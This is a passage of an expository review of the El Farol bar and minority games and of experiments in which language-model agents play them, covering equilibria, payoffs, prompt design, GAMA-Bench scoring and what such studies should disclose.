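# Language-model agents in the El Farol bar and minority games

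## The El Farol and minority games

The El Farol bar game and the minority game are simple models of competition for a limited resource. In the El Farol bar game, each member of a group decides every week whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only up to a certain number of visitors. In the minority game, each player picks one of two sides, and the players on the side with fewer players win. Both games run for many rounds, and all players choose at the same time. A choice turns out badly if too many players make it, so players need to choose differently from one another, which is called anti-coordination. Drivers picking between two roads have the same problem, as do traders deciding whether to buy or sell.

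Economists and physicists have studied the games since the 1990s, mostly by simulating players that follow short fixed rules. Since 2024, researchers have also used language-model agents as players. In each round, such an agent's choice is a language model's reply to a prompt containing the rules and some history of earlier rounds. The older work is still the best preparation for running or judging these experiments because it establishes what good play is and how purely selfish players can appear to cooperate as a group.

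### Arthur's bar

El Farol is a real bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, which used to offer Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each decide every week, without talking to one another, whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them turn up. They know only the attendance in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and stays at home if they expect more.

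Suppose that all 100 trust the same forecast. If it predicts an attendance of 40, everyone goes and the bar holds 100. If it predicts 80, nobody goes and the bar is empty. The forecast fails in both cases because people believed it, a predicament that Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem* likens to the Liar's Paradox. No method of forecasting can then be the correct one for everybody, and a player cannot deduce which method to use without knowing which methods the others are using. (A shared *probability* of going escapes the argument. People who each toss their own coin can follow one rule and still act differently.)

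Arthur instead modeled players who reason by trial and error. He wrote several dozen predictors, simple rules that forecast next week's attendance from past attendance, such as the same as last week, the average of the last four weeks, the same as two weeks ago, last week's figure mirrored around 50, or a constant like 67. He copied these many times and gave each player a random set of 6, 12 or 23, depending on the version. Each week, a player follows whichever of their predictors has recently been most accurate and goes to the bar or stays home accordingly. Once the attendance is known, the player updates the accuracy of all their predictors, including the ones they didn't use. Nothing in the simulation is random after the predictors are assigned.

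Average attendance converged to 60 in all of Arthur's runs. Cycles did not last, because players whose predictors detected a three-week pattern of crowding stayed at home and helped break it. At any time, about 40 percent of the predictors in use forecast attendance above 60 and about 60 percent forecast attendance below it, though the predictors in each group kept changing. Arthur explained this balance with a thought experiment. If 70 percent of the predictors in use forecast above 60 for a long time, only about 30 people would go. Predictors with forecasts near 30 would then become more accurate, and players would switch to them and return to the bar.

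An average attendance of 60 proves little, because attendance that alternated between 20 one week and 100 the next would also average 60. Challet, Marsili and Ottino, in *Shedding light on El Farol*, call the convergence of the average "trivial" under very generic conditions. But the average doesn't converge to 60 in every case. Arthur noted that if every predictor could only forecast below 60, all 100 people would go every week. De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, review a version of the game in which the strategies have an adjustable bias towards going. In that version, the average settles at the bar's limit only if the bias lies in a window around the right proportion. The rule for choosing among predictors also matters. Cohen and Restrepo (2023), in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics in the El Farol Bar*,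 consider cases where attendance is always too high or always too low, and describe the variety of strategies in use as critical to reaching a stable state.

Arthur did not say what a player who expects exactly 60 people should do, so anyone reusing the original game needs to settle this first. Read strictly, "fewer than 60" makes a crowd of 60 too large. Later papers mostly describe a bar with 60 seats and count a full bar as pleasant, which makes 60 the capacity, the largest attendance at which going is still worthwhile. The two readings differ by one person, which matters little with 100 players but is a tenth of the population in a group of ten.

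### The minority game and its volatility

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), the physicists Challet and Zhang reduced the bar problem to a form that is easier to analyse. In each round, an odd number of players, N, choose between two sides, so one side is always smaller, and each player on that side gets one point. The players learn only which side won, not the attendance, and remember only the last m results. A strategy is a table with 2^m rows, one for each possible run of m results, and each row names the side to take next. For m = 3, a table has eight rows, and there are 256 different tables. Each player draws a few tables at random and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, the player credits each table that named the winning side, whether or not the player used it, and in the next round follows the table with the most credit.

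At most (N − 1)/2 players can win a round, or 50 out of 101. At the other extreme, only one player wins. Because the two sides are interchangeable, average attendance at either is about N/2 however badly the group plays, so the spread around the average is more informative. Volatility is the variance of attendance over rounds, usually divided by the number of players. High volatility means that winning sides are small and more players could have won.

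The natural baseline is a group of players who choose sides by tossing fair coins. The number of players on a given side then has variance N/4, so volatility is 1/4, the value in *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model*. Other authors score the two sides as +1 and −1 and sum the scores. This doubles every deviation and quadruples the variance, so coin tossing gives a volatility of 1, as in Kets (2007), *The minority game*. Anyone comparing a new experiment with a published curve has to check which scoring the curve uses, because confusing the two changes volatility by a factor of four.

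In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo measured how the spread of attendance depends on memory. They gave 101 players two tables each and ran 32 games for each memory length m. With short memories, attendance varied far more than it would if players chose by coin flip. The spread fell as memory grew, dropped below the coin-flip level, reached its lowest point at m = 6 and then rose slowly back towards that level. They repeated the games with groups of 11 to 1001 players and found that the spread depends, to a first approximation, only on the ratio 2^m/N, where N is the number of players.

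They placed the minimum near a ratio of 0.5, but later work puts it lower. Kets reports the formula S/2 − 0.66, where S is the number of tables per player, which gives 0.34 for two tables and 0.84 for three. Saw and Chew (2019), in *No-boarding buses*, redrew the curve by averaging 100 runs of 20,000 rounds and also put the boundary at about 0.34 for two tables. For 101 players, a ratio of 0.34 corresponds to a memory of about five rounds.

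Savit and colleagues also explained why players do so badly when memories are short. If the group is large compared with the number of possible runs of past results, no table has an advantage the first time a given run comes up, and the players split roughly evenly. If side 1 turns out to be the smaller, every table that lists side 1 for that run gains a point. The next time the run comes up, a player chooses side 1 if at least one of their two tables lists it, which has a probability of 1 − (1/2 × 1/2), or 75 percent. About 76 of 101 players therefore choose side 1 and lose, leaving about 25 winners where 50 were possible. The tables that list side 0 then catch up, so the split is roughly even the next time, and the cycle repeats. The same thing happens for every run of results.

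This is herding, meaning that players make the same choice more often than they would if they chose independently. They herd without imitating each other, because they apply similar rules to the same public record.

Kets explains that crowding sets in when N exceeds roughly 2^m, even though the number of possible tables is vastly larger, because most tables are near-copies of others. Two tables lead to substantially different play only if they disagree on every row or are statistically unrelated, and the number of tables that differ in this sense grows only in proportion to 2^m. When N is much larger than 2^m, large crowds follow similar tables and few players follow the opposite ones. Around the critical ratio, the groups following a table and its opposite are similar in size, so their moves cancel and the players do better than they would by tossing coins. When 2^m is much larger than N,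 hardly any two players have related tables, and the group behaves almost like independent coin-tossers.

Selfish players can produce low volatility, so low volatility doesn't by itself show that players are being considerate. Every player in Challet and Zhang's model is selfish by construction, and Kets states that the improvement over coin flips comes from players pursuing their own return. Kets also reviews two results that support this point. In the crowded region, volatility falls if players do not always follow their best-scoring table, because a little noise stops them from all overreacting at once. Players also settle into an almost perfectly even split if they account for how their own move would have changed the result. Otherwise, they credit an unused table with wins that their own move would have turned into losses.

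The outcome also depends on whether the same players take part in every round. When Saw and Chew simulated a pool of 2N players and drew N of them at random for each round, the herding at short memory disappeared. Rotating the participants in an experiment therefore changes the game, even if the written rules stay the same.

Challet and colleagues argue that the known results for the minority game apply directly to El Farol, where capacity need not be half the players. In the version that De Martino and Marsili review, when players had a memory of two rounds, attendance fluctuated most if their bias matched the capacity. This peak shrank and then vanished as memory grew. The ratio 2^m/N is harder to apply to language-model agents, because they hold no fixed tables and m is not the number of past rounds printed in the prompt. A hundred copies of one model could read fifty rounds of history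 and all draw the same conclusion. The mechanism, in which many players respond alike to shared information, does carry over.

### Equilibria and the payoff of a visit

The minority game has many Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Any split with one more player on one side than on the other is an equilibrium, since a losing player who switches sides puts the other side in the majority and loses again. With 5 players there are 20 such splits. Kets points out that none of them stands out, so players who cannot talk cannot know which one to aim for. In exactly one equilibrium, all players use the same strategy. This is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where each player tosses a fair coin to choose a side. In other equilibria, some players always choose the same side while others randomise.

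In the bar game, let an uncrowded visit be worth U, a crowded visit −C, and an evening at home H, with H between the two. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) uses these payoffs with H set to zero. If exactly 60 people go, none of them would gain by staying home, because U is more than H, and none of the 40 at home would gain by going, because a 61st visitor would get −C. Every way of choosing the 60 is therefore an equilibrium, and there are about 10^28 ways. If people repeat one of these equilibria every week, the same 60 always go and the other 40 never do.

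The symmetric mixed equilibrium follows from asking when a player is indifferent. Let q be the chance that a player who goes finds the bar uncrowded, which requires that at most 59 of the other 99 go. Going is worth qU − (1 − q)C on average and staying at home is worth H. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives

q = (H + C)/(U + C).

A selfish player should go if q is higher than this threshold and stay at home if it is lower. The more often the others go, the smaller q becomes, so only one common probability of going puts q exactly at the threshold. With U = 1, C = 1 and H = 0, the chance of an uncrowded bar must be 0.5, and in Arthur's group everyone goes with probability 0.601. If a crowded evening is three times as bad (C = 3), q must be 0.75 and the probability of going falls to about 0.57. If an uncrowded evening is three times as good (U = 3), q need only be 0.25 and the probability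 rises to about 0.63. Self-interested players therefore aim at an attendance that depends on the payoffs and need not equal capacity, which matters when choosing what to compare attendance with.

The formula also implies that a selfish player should always go if a crowded evening is as good as one at home, because H then equals −C and the required q is zero. The documentation for *El Farol* in the NetLogo Models Library, a runnable version of Arthur's simulation, notes this about the model's own rules. Arthur's players stay at home when they forecast a crowd because the program has them act on their forecasts, whatever the payoff. Zambrano (2004) later computed the mixed equilibria of the bar game and showed analytically why attendance in Arthur's simulation comes to resemble them.

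### Individual payoff, group total and equal shares

"Playing well" can mean that each player earns as much as possible given what the others do, that the group earns as much as possible in total, or that everyone earns about the same. An outcome can meet one of these standards and fail another, as simple arithmetic shows for Arthur's group (100 players, capacity 60, U = 1, C = 1, H = 0).

| Pattern of play | Average group total per week | Average per player | Can one player gain by deviating? |
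|---|---|---|---|
| The same 60 always go | 60 | 1 for 60 players, 0 for 40 | No |
| A rota fills the 60 places | 60 | 0.6 for everyone | No |
| Everyone goes with probability 0.5 | about 48 | about 0.48 for everyone | Yes, by always going |
| Everyone goes with probability 0.601 (symmetric mixed equilibrium) | 0 | 0 for everyone | No |

The last row surprises most people. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between going and staying at home, so each earns on average exactly what staying at home is worth. The outcome is perfectly equal and individually rational, but the group gains nothing from having a bar. They would all be better off if they all went a little less often, but each would then be tempted to go more.

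The fixed split, by contrast, wastes no places but shares them as unequally as possible. Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011), in *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, discuss the equivalent for two restaurants and call it "socially efficient" but very unfair, since one group wins every day and the other never does. A rota would satisfy all three standards, but the players would have to settle on one without an organiser.

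Dhar and colleagues propose a less demanding strategy in which players on the uncrowded side stay and those on the crowded side switch with a small probability, set so that the expected number of switchers roughly equals the surplus. If the surplus is 100, about 100 players switch, give or take 10, so the next surplus is around 10 and the one after that around 3. Identical players using private randomness get close to an even split within a few rounds, and while a surplus remains, none of them gains by deviating. The rule requires the exact attendance figure, which players don't see in the standard minority game. It also breaks down once the split is as even as possible, because the losers then have good reason to upset it and no switching probability is stable. To fix this, Dhar and colleagues propose occasionally reshuffling the whole group, which reduces efficiency somewhat.

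An experiment that reports only attendance cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table. For that it needs a record of who went.

### The harm of one extra visitor

If 60 people are in the bar and a 61st walks in, each of the 60 drops from U to −C, a combined loss of 60 × (U + C), and the newcomer gets −C instead of H. With the payoffs above, the group total falls from 60 to −61. An extra visitor does this much damage only when the bar is exactly at capacity. Below capacity, the newcomer gains U − H and harms nobody. Above capacity, the newcomer hurts only themselves, because these payoffs assume that a crowded bar cannot get worse.

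Restraint, meaning staying home for any reason, is therefore not generous in itself. If the bar has room, a player who stays home leaves a place empty and helps no one. If the bar is certain to be full, staying home protects the 60 people inside, but a purely selfish player would also stay home, because going would bring a payoff of −C. Concern for others means being willing to give up one's own payoff because going would lower other players' payoffs. It leads to a different choice from self-interest only when the player is unsure how many will come.

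Let r be the chance that exactly 60 others go. A player who weighs everyone's payoff equally subtracts the expected harm to the others, r × 60 × (U + C), from the value of a visit, and so goes only if q is at least (H + C)/(U + C) + 60r. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, r is about 8 percent, so one more visit lowers the others' combined payoff by nearly 10 points on average, while the visitor expects to gain nothing over an evening at home. A player who cared about the group would certainly stay home, but would give up nothing by doing so, and an observer could not tell that player from a selfish one who stayed home by chance. Evidence of concern for the group has to come from situations where going clearly gives the player a higher expected payoff than staying home.

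The minority game is a poor source of such evidence because crowding only transfers points from one group to another. If a player joins a winning side of 50 out of 101, that side becomes the majority and its 50 winners lose their points, but the 50 players left on the other side now win, so the total stays at 50. When the El Farol bar is overcrowded, the people there lose the benefit of going and no one else gains it.

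### How a language-model agent plays a round

In an experiment with language-model agents, an ordinary computer program runs the game. It sends the model a separate prompt for each player, containing the rules, the payoffs and some record of earlier rounds. The model replies, often with some reasoning followed by a choice in a prescribed form such as "go" or "stay". Once the program has extracted every player's choice, it counts the attendance, calculates the payoffs and adds the results to the record for the next prompts. The moves are simultaneous even if the program collects them one by one, because no player sees another's choice before the count.

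Arthur's players learn by updating the scores of their predictors. A language model normally does not change between rounds, so an agent can adapt only to what its prompt contains, and one that sees no history starts afresh every time. Agents can still differ within a round because a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely continuation. Two copies of the same model with identical prompts and settings have the same probability of answering "go". If that probability is 0.6, a hundred copies choose independently and 60 go on average. If it is close to 0 or 1, nearly all the copies make the same choice, as they would if everybody shared a single forecast.

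## Writing the rules and prompts for the agents

A language-model agent can draw only on its prompt and what its model learned in training, so attendance depends heavily on how the experimenter writes the rules and presents the history. These decisions differed widely between two experiments with nearly the same bar.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, introduced GAMA-Bench, a benchmark of eight games for groups of language-model agents. None of the 16 earlier studies they surveyed had used the El Farol bar game, so GAMA-Bench appears to be the first benchmark to include it. Ten copies of one model played for 20 rounds at a temperature of 1, and the researchers ran each game five times. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, also had ten identical agents play for 20 rounds,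 and the bar game was one of their six games. They ran all the agents on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download, and varied which agents could see one another's past choices.

### Payoffs

The two experiments have the same payoff for an uncrowded visit but differ in everything else. The values in the lower half of the table are calculated from each set of payoffs using the indifference condition, (H + C)/(U + C), and some arithmetic.

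| | Huang and colleagues (GAMA-Bench) | Ilami and Heydari |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded visit | 10 | 10 |
| Evening at home | 5 | 1 |
| Crowded visit | 0 | −2 |
| The bar is crowded if | more than 60% go | 70% or more go |
| Capacity with ten agents | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of an uncrowded bar that makes a selfish agent indifferent | 50% | 25% |
| Probability of going in the symmetric mixed equilibrium | 0.61 | 0.71 |
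| Average attendance in that equilibrium | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Share of rounds above capacity in that equilibrium | 40% | 67% |
| Group total if exactly six go | 80 | 64 |
| Group total if everyone stays home | 50 | 10 |

In Ilami and Heydari's bar, a self-interested agent should go even if it expects a crowd nearly three times out of four, because a crowded visit scores 3 points less than staying home and an uncrowded one scores 9 more. If all ten agents reason this way, the bar is crowded in two rounds out of three, so frequent crowding in that experiment is not a sign of poor reasoning. The same frequency of crowding in GAMA-Bench would mean that agents were going more often than their own payoffs justify.

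GAMA-Bench takes the payoffs from the earlier example for Arthur's group (1, 0 and −1), multiplies them by five and adds five. This doesn't change what a selfish player should do, because the threshold depends only on the ratios between payoff differences. It is an equilibrium for any six agents to go while the other four stay home, and there are 210 ways to pick the six. Huang and colleagues therefore make a mistake when they describe the game as having no equilibrium in which players choose without randomising. They also take going with probability 60 percent as the optimal strategy, which is nearly right for a selfish agent here, but only because these payoffs put the threshold at one half. With Ilami and Heydari's payoffs, the equilibrium probability of going is 0.71 for a bar of the same size.

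The payoff for staying home also determines how many points agents lose by being cautious. A group of ten that never goes out earns 50 of a possible 80 points per round under GAMA-Bench's payoffs, but would earn only 10 of 64 under Ilami and Heydari's. An experimenter could test whether agents respond to payoffs at all by running both sets with otherwise identical wording. If the agents are selfish, about one more of the ten should go to the bar under Ilami and Heydari's payoffs. If attendance stays the same, the agents are probably reacting to the stated capacity or the tone of the prompt.

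### Group size and capacity

Both bars hold six people because both groups have ten members. With 20 agents, a limit of "at most 60 percent" would admit 12 and "fewer than 70 percent" would admit 13. With 100 agents, they would admit 60 and 69. Agents given a percentage need to know the group size to calculate the capacity. GAMA-Bench's prompt includes the number of players, while Ilami and Heydari's rules give only the percentage. Writing the capacity as a number of people is safer.

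Group size also affects how much attendance varies as a share of the group. If each agent independently goes to the bar with probability 0.6, the standard deviation of attendance is about 1.5 in a group of ten, or 15 percent of the group, and about 5 in a group of 100, or 5 percent. Results from two experiments can therefore differ widely on this measure even if the agents behave identically.

GAMA-Bench's agents also know that there will be 20 rounds. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation, mainly because in some games a player gains by betraying the others in the last round. In the bar game, knowing the number of rounds could affect whether an agent tolerates crowded evenings early on to drive others away, since doing so helps only if enough rounds remain. Ilami and Heydari tell their agents only that they will play many rounds with the same group.

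### The record of earlier rounds

GAMA-Bench presents history as a running conversation, in which the program adds each round's result as a new message and keeps the agent's earlier answers. Ilami and Heydari's program instead writes a new message each round that lists the agent's past choices and outcomes. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested whether such differences matter.

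Their 18 agents repeatedly chose routes through a small road network in which a route gets slower as more agents take it. The design copies a 2009 laboratory study by Rapoport and colleagues, whose human participants approached equilibrium after enough rounds. Goodyear and colleagues varied three features of the history and tried every combination, which gave eight versions of the prompt:

- The record covered either the agent's own past routes or everyone's.
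- The feedback was either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned with the best route.
- The history was either the full conversation or a summary, usually in the form of a table.

Agents came closer to equilibrium with a summary than with the full conversation, and with regret than with payoffs. They also came closer when the record left out what the others had done, because they switched routes less often. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that a summary helps because it is simpler and more structured, and that regret helps because it shows an agent how to change its choice, while a payoff shows only how the last choice turned out. The result on other agents' actions is consistent with the minority game, where agents herd when they share a public record.

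These effects should have the same direction in the bar game, but their size may differ, because delays on a road build up gradually, whereas one extra visitor to a full bar ruins the evening for everyone there. Play close to equilibrium can also be bad for the group. Goodyear and colleagues chose a network known for Braess's paradox, in which adding a road leaves every driver worse off once they have all adjusted to it. They kept the entire history in every version, so they did not test how many past rounds a prompt should contain.

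A program that calculates regret in the bar game must account for the agent's own effect on attendance. Suppose six agents went and a seventh stayed home. Under GAMA-Bench's rules, each visitor earned 10 points and the absent agent earned 5, so a program that only compares payoffs would report a regret of 5. But that agent would have been the seventh visitor and earned nothing, so its true regret is zero. The error encourages agents who were right to stay home to go next time. Reporting regret also lets agents who stayed home work out whether there was room, which some experiments don't intend.

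### Whether agents at home learn the attendance

GAMA-Bench has two settings. In the Explicit setting, every agent learns the attendance, as in Arthur's model. In the Implicit setting, agents who stay home receive their 5 points but learn nothing about the bar, though visitors can still infer from their own payoff whether it was crowded. Polenakis and colleagues propose a bar game in which each visitor sees only some of the other people present.

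Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 agents with full information and in the Implicit setting. In both cases, the agents tended to go in the first round, found the bar overcrowded and then became more likely to stay home. With full information, attendance fluctuated before it steadied. In the Implicit setting, the agents took from roughly round 2 to round 6 to discover that the bar had room again, and the average probability of going settled at a lower level.

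When agents learn about the bar only by going, the lower attendance is easy to explain without any difference in attitude. An agent that goes on a bad night and then stays home gets no evidence that conditions have improved, so mistaken pessimism lasts longer than mistaken optimism, which one crowded visit corrects. Low attendance may then look like restraint when the agents simply lack information. Ilami and Heydari avoid this problem by telling every agent after each round whether the bar was overcrowded and how many attended.

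### How to read GAMA-Bench's scores

The benchmark's published El Farol scores come only from the Implicit setting. The formula takes the share of agents who went in each round, measures its distance from the capacity share R, ignores the sign, and averages over the K rounds:

S = (1/K) × Σ |attendance/N − R|

It then converts S to a scale on which 100 is best:

Score = 100 × (max(R, 1 − R) − S) / max(R, 1 − R)

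With R = 0.6 and ten agents, the score falls by 16.7 points for each agent by which attendance differs from six on average. The table converts the scores back into this average difference, measured in agents, and includes some simple patterns of play for comparison.

| Model or pattern of play | Score | Average distance from six agents |
|---|---|---|
| *Exactly six go every round* | 100 | 0 |
| *Each agent goes with probability 0.6, independently* | about 80 | 1.2 |
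| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 1.5 |
| *Each agent tosses a fair coin* | about 75 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (0613) | 74.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 (0125) | 68.7 | 1.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | 64.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.7 | 2.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 39.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 33.5 | 4.0 |
| *Everyone goes every round* | 33.3 | 4.0 |
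| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.0 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| *Everyone goes and nobody goes, in alternate rounds* | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| *Nobody goes* | 0 | 6.0 |

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported the same figures in the final version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*. All 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking should not guide expectations of current models, but the scores are still useful as a lesson in measurement.

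The best average scores match those expected from agents that decide by tossing a fair coin. GPT-3.5 went about half the time regardless of capacity, which Huang and colleagues interpret as random behaviour. They treat going with probability 0.6 as the optimal strategy, but ten agents using it would score only about 80 on average, because the number who go is rarely exactly six. With 100 agents, the same strategy would score above 93. A score of 70 in one experiment and 85 in another may therefore reflect group size alone.

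GPT-4 Turbo's score of 23 corresponds to a nearly empty bar. Attendance can exceed the capacity of six by at most four, so an average distance of 4.6 from capacity requires many rounds far below it. If attendance never went above six, about 1.4 agents went per round. Huang and colleagues report that the model favoured staying home. They attribute this to caution and give the same explanation for Llama 3.1 405B. In the Implicit setting, agents who stayed home could not learn that the bar was empty, which may also explain the low attendance. The published scores do not separate the two explanations. Consideration for others is an unlikely motive for staying away from a bar with four free places.

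For some other models, the score doesn't show whether too many or too few agents went to the bar. A group would get Gemini 1.0 Pro's 33.5 if every agent went each round, but also if only two did. A group that swings between a full bar and an empty one scores about the same as one that sends a single agent. The formula also penalises attendance of five and of seven equally, though the group earns 75 points with five and 15 with seven. Average attendance, the share of rounds above capacity and the group's total payoff would each have been more informative.

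Scores varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o's five runs with identical settings scored 95.0, 41.7, 70.8, 55.0 and 87.5. In the first run, attendance differed from six by 0.3 agents on average, much less than would be expected if the agents had chosen independently. In the second, it differed by 3.5. An experimenter who stopped after one run could have reported either excellent coordination or near failure.

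Huang and colleagues also varied the capacity, partly because the standard version of the game probably appears in the models' training data. The extreme settings make good comprehension checks. At a capacity of zero, every visit is crowded and earns nothing, so no agent should go. GPT-4o's agents went in 1 percent of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro's in about 20 percent and Llama 3.1 70B's in 27 percent. At a capacity of 100 percent, a visit always earns 10, so every agent should go, but GPT-4o's agents stayed home in roughly 17 percent of cases, Gemini's in 34 percent and Llama's in 28 percent. An agent that goes to a bar where it is certain to lose has misread the rules or is ignoring them, so its choices at ordinary capacities are weak evidence of strategy.

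### Wording, persona and temperature

GAMA-Bench's prompt ends with an instruction to maximise fun by going if the agent predicts that fewer than R of the players will go, and staying home otherwise. This rule is correct for GAMA-Bench's capacity only if the agent leaves itself out of the count. If it expects five others to go and counts itself as the sixth, it should go, because the bar is still uncrowded with six players. But six is not fewer than six, so an agent that follows the rule literally stays home and leaves a place empty.

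Ilami and Heydari's prompt, by contrast, encourages agents to go. It describes going as "usually the better choice", calls a crowd the only risk and advises staying home only if the agent expects too many others. In short pilot runs, they adjusted the payoffs and thresholds of their games until information could affect the results, and they deliberately chose a framing for the bar that produced swings in attendance instead of what they call a "home-herding collapse". They fixed these settings before the main runs and used the same rules in every condition, so their comparisons between conditions are still valid. But because they selected a prompt that drew agents to the bar, the general level of attendance is weak evidence of how willing Qwen2.5 is to go without that encouragement.

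The advice and the payoffs can also conflict. Most readers would take "expect" to mean "think more likely than not". An agent that puts the chance of an uncrowded bar at 40 percent would then stay home if it followed the advice, but go if it followed the payoffs, because a visit is worthwhile when that chance is above 25 percent. An experimenter who wants to observe how agents weigh payoffs should state the payoffs and leave out the advice.

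To test sensitivity to phrasing, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite their prompts four other ways. GPT-3.5's score ranged from 65.8 to 75.8 across the five wordings, hardly more than its range of 66.7 to 73.3 across five repeats of one wording. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranged from 27.5 to 60.8 across wordings but only from 30.8 to 41.7 across repeats, so phrasing probably mattered there. GPT-4o's range was wide in both cases. They ran each wording only once, so the results can't show how much of a difference came from the wording. A proper test needs several runs of each. Paraphrases also need checking by hand. In one rewritten prompt for another game, "average" became "median" in the rules, even though the researchers had reviewed the new versions.

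A prompt can also include a persona, a line telling the model what sort of character it is. In a single run, describing GPT-3.5 as a selfish and greedy assistant lowered its score from 73.3 to 63.3.

Temperature can greatly affect the score. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.2 at a temperature of 1 and 6.7 at 0, where the bar must have been almost empty in most rounds. At 0, copies of a model that receive the same prompt give essentially the same answer, and in the Implicit setting, copies that all stay home keep receiving the same prompt. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37.5 at both temperatures. Ilami and Heydari used 0.7 throughout.

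Whether an agent gives its reasoning before or after its choice affects the reasoning's value as evidence. Ilami and Heydari ask for the choice first and then a rationale of at most 12 words. Because a language model writes its reply from left to right, that rationale can explain the choice but cannot have contributed to it. An experimenter who wants the agent to reason before it acts has to request the reasoning first. GAMA-Bench tried this with an instruction to think step by step, and GPT-3.5's El Farol score fell only slightly, from 73.3 to 71.7.

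### Replies the program cannot read

Both experiments require replies in JSON, a format that a program can read. Some model will eventually answer "it depends", run out of space before deciding or name an option that doesn't exist. The program must then handle the lack of a valid move. It can ask again, repeat the agent's previous choice, pick at random, count the agent as absent or stop the run.

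Counting invalid replies as staying home is convenient, but it makes agents look more cautious than they are. Suppose ten agents go with probability 0.6 whenever they give a valid answer, and one reply in ten is invalid. Average attendance drops from 6 to 5.4, and the share of rounds above capacity falls from 38 to 25 percent, even though the probability of going in a valid answer hasn't changed. If one model produces more invalid replies than another, it will seem more cautious because of its formatting errors.

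Asking again after an invalid reply is usually better, but it can also distort the results. Replies that hit a length limit tend to have the longest reasoning, so discarding them gives more weight to answers with shorter reasoning. The experimenter should record the original reply and the number of attempts, and check whether the conclusions hold if invalid replies count as going instead of staying.

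### What to disclose

A reader can interpret an experiment of this kind only if the authors provide the following:

- the three payoffs, the number of agents and the capacity as a number of people, with a note of which of these the agents know
- the full text of the prompt, including any persona and any sentence that recommends a choice
- what changed during pilot runs, and what the researchers were trying to obtain or avoid when they changed it
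- an example of the prompt from a late round, so that readers can see how many past rounds it covers, whose choices it includes and whether it gives payoffs or regret
- what an agent learns about the bar after staying home
- whether the agents know the number of rounds, and whether the same agents play in all of them
- the exact model version, the temperature, the limit on reply length and whether reasoning comes before or after the choice
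- the rule for invalid replies and how often the program applied it, separately for each model and condition
- the number of independent runs and the result of each one
- every agent's choice in every round, from which others can calculate attendance, payoffs and who went

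## Choosing what to compare attendance with

An overload rate, the share of rounds in which attendance exceeds capacity, is hard to judge without another rate to compare it with. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), language-model agents in groups of three or four each decided every round whether to request one unit of a shared resource. With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8 percent of rounds. The models look poor compared with four players tossing fair coins, who would overload it in about 31 percent of rounds, but ordinary compared with four self-interested players in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, who would overload it in about 57 percent.

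### The capacity-matching coin flip

The simplest reference is a player who goes with probability C/N, independently of the others, where N is the number of players and C is now the capacity (not the cost of a crowded evening, as in the earlier payoff formulas). Average attendance then equals capacity. If each player goes with probability p, the chance of an overload is one minus the chance that at most C of them go:

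P(overload) = 1 − Σ (N choose a) × p^a × (1 − p)^(N − a), summed over a = 0, 1, …, C

Mori and Johnson work this out for the three combinations of N and C in their experiments:

- For three agents and one place, p is 1/3. Nobody goes with probability 8/27 and exactly one goes with probability 12/27, which leaves 7/27, or 25.9 percent, for an overload.
- For three agents and two places, p is 2/3. An overload requires all three to go, which has a probability of 8/27, or 29.6 percent.
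- For four agents and two places, p is 1/2. Three or four agents go with probability 5/16, or 31.25 percent.

The rate has to be recalculated for every group size and capacity. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) uses the same reference for seven agents and capacities from one to six, for which the formula gives rates between 26 and 36 percent. The rate is 38 percent for ten agents with six places and 46 percent for Arthur's 100 people with 60. An overload rate of 40 percent would therefore be worse than the reference for three agents but better than it for a hundred.

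Matching capacity on average doesn't minimise overload. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that players can always reduce overload by going less often, which leaves capacity unused. If three agents share one place, each matches capacity on average by going with probability 1/3. Lowering that probability to 0.2 reduces overload from 26 to 10 percent of rounds, but the place stays empty in 51 percent of rounds instead of 30. A group with less overload than the coin flip may just be using the resource less, so the comparison should include average attendance.

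The coin flip is also a low standard. Agents need to know only N and C to use it, with no memory or reasoning, and a rota would do better by filling every place without overload.

### The equilibrium depends on the payoff for staying

The second comparison is with what self-interested players would do. Mori and Johnson give an agent +1 for going when attendance is within capacity or staying home when attendance exceeds it, and −1 otherwise. Staying home therefore has no fixed value, unlike in the bar games described so far.

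Mori and Johnson do not calculate the symmetric mixed equilibrium of this game, but it follows from their payoffs. Going wins if at most C − 1 of the other agents go, and staying wins if at least C + 1 do. If exactly C others go, the agent loses either way. An agent is indifferent when going and staying are equally likely to win.

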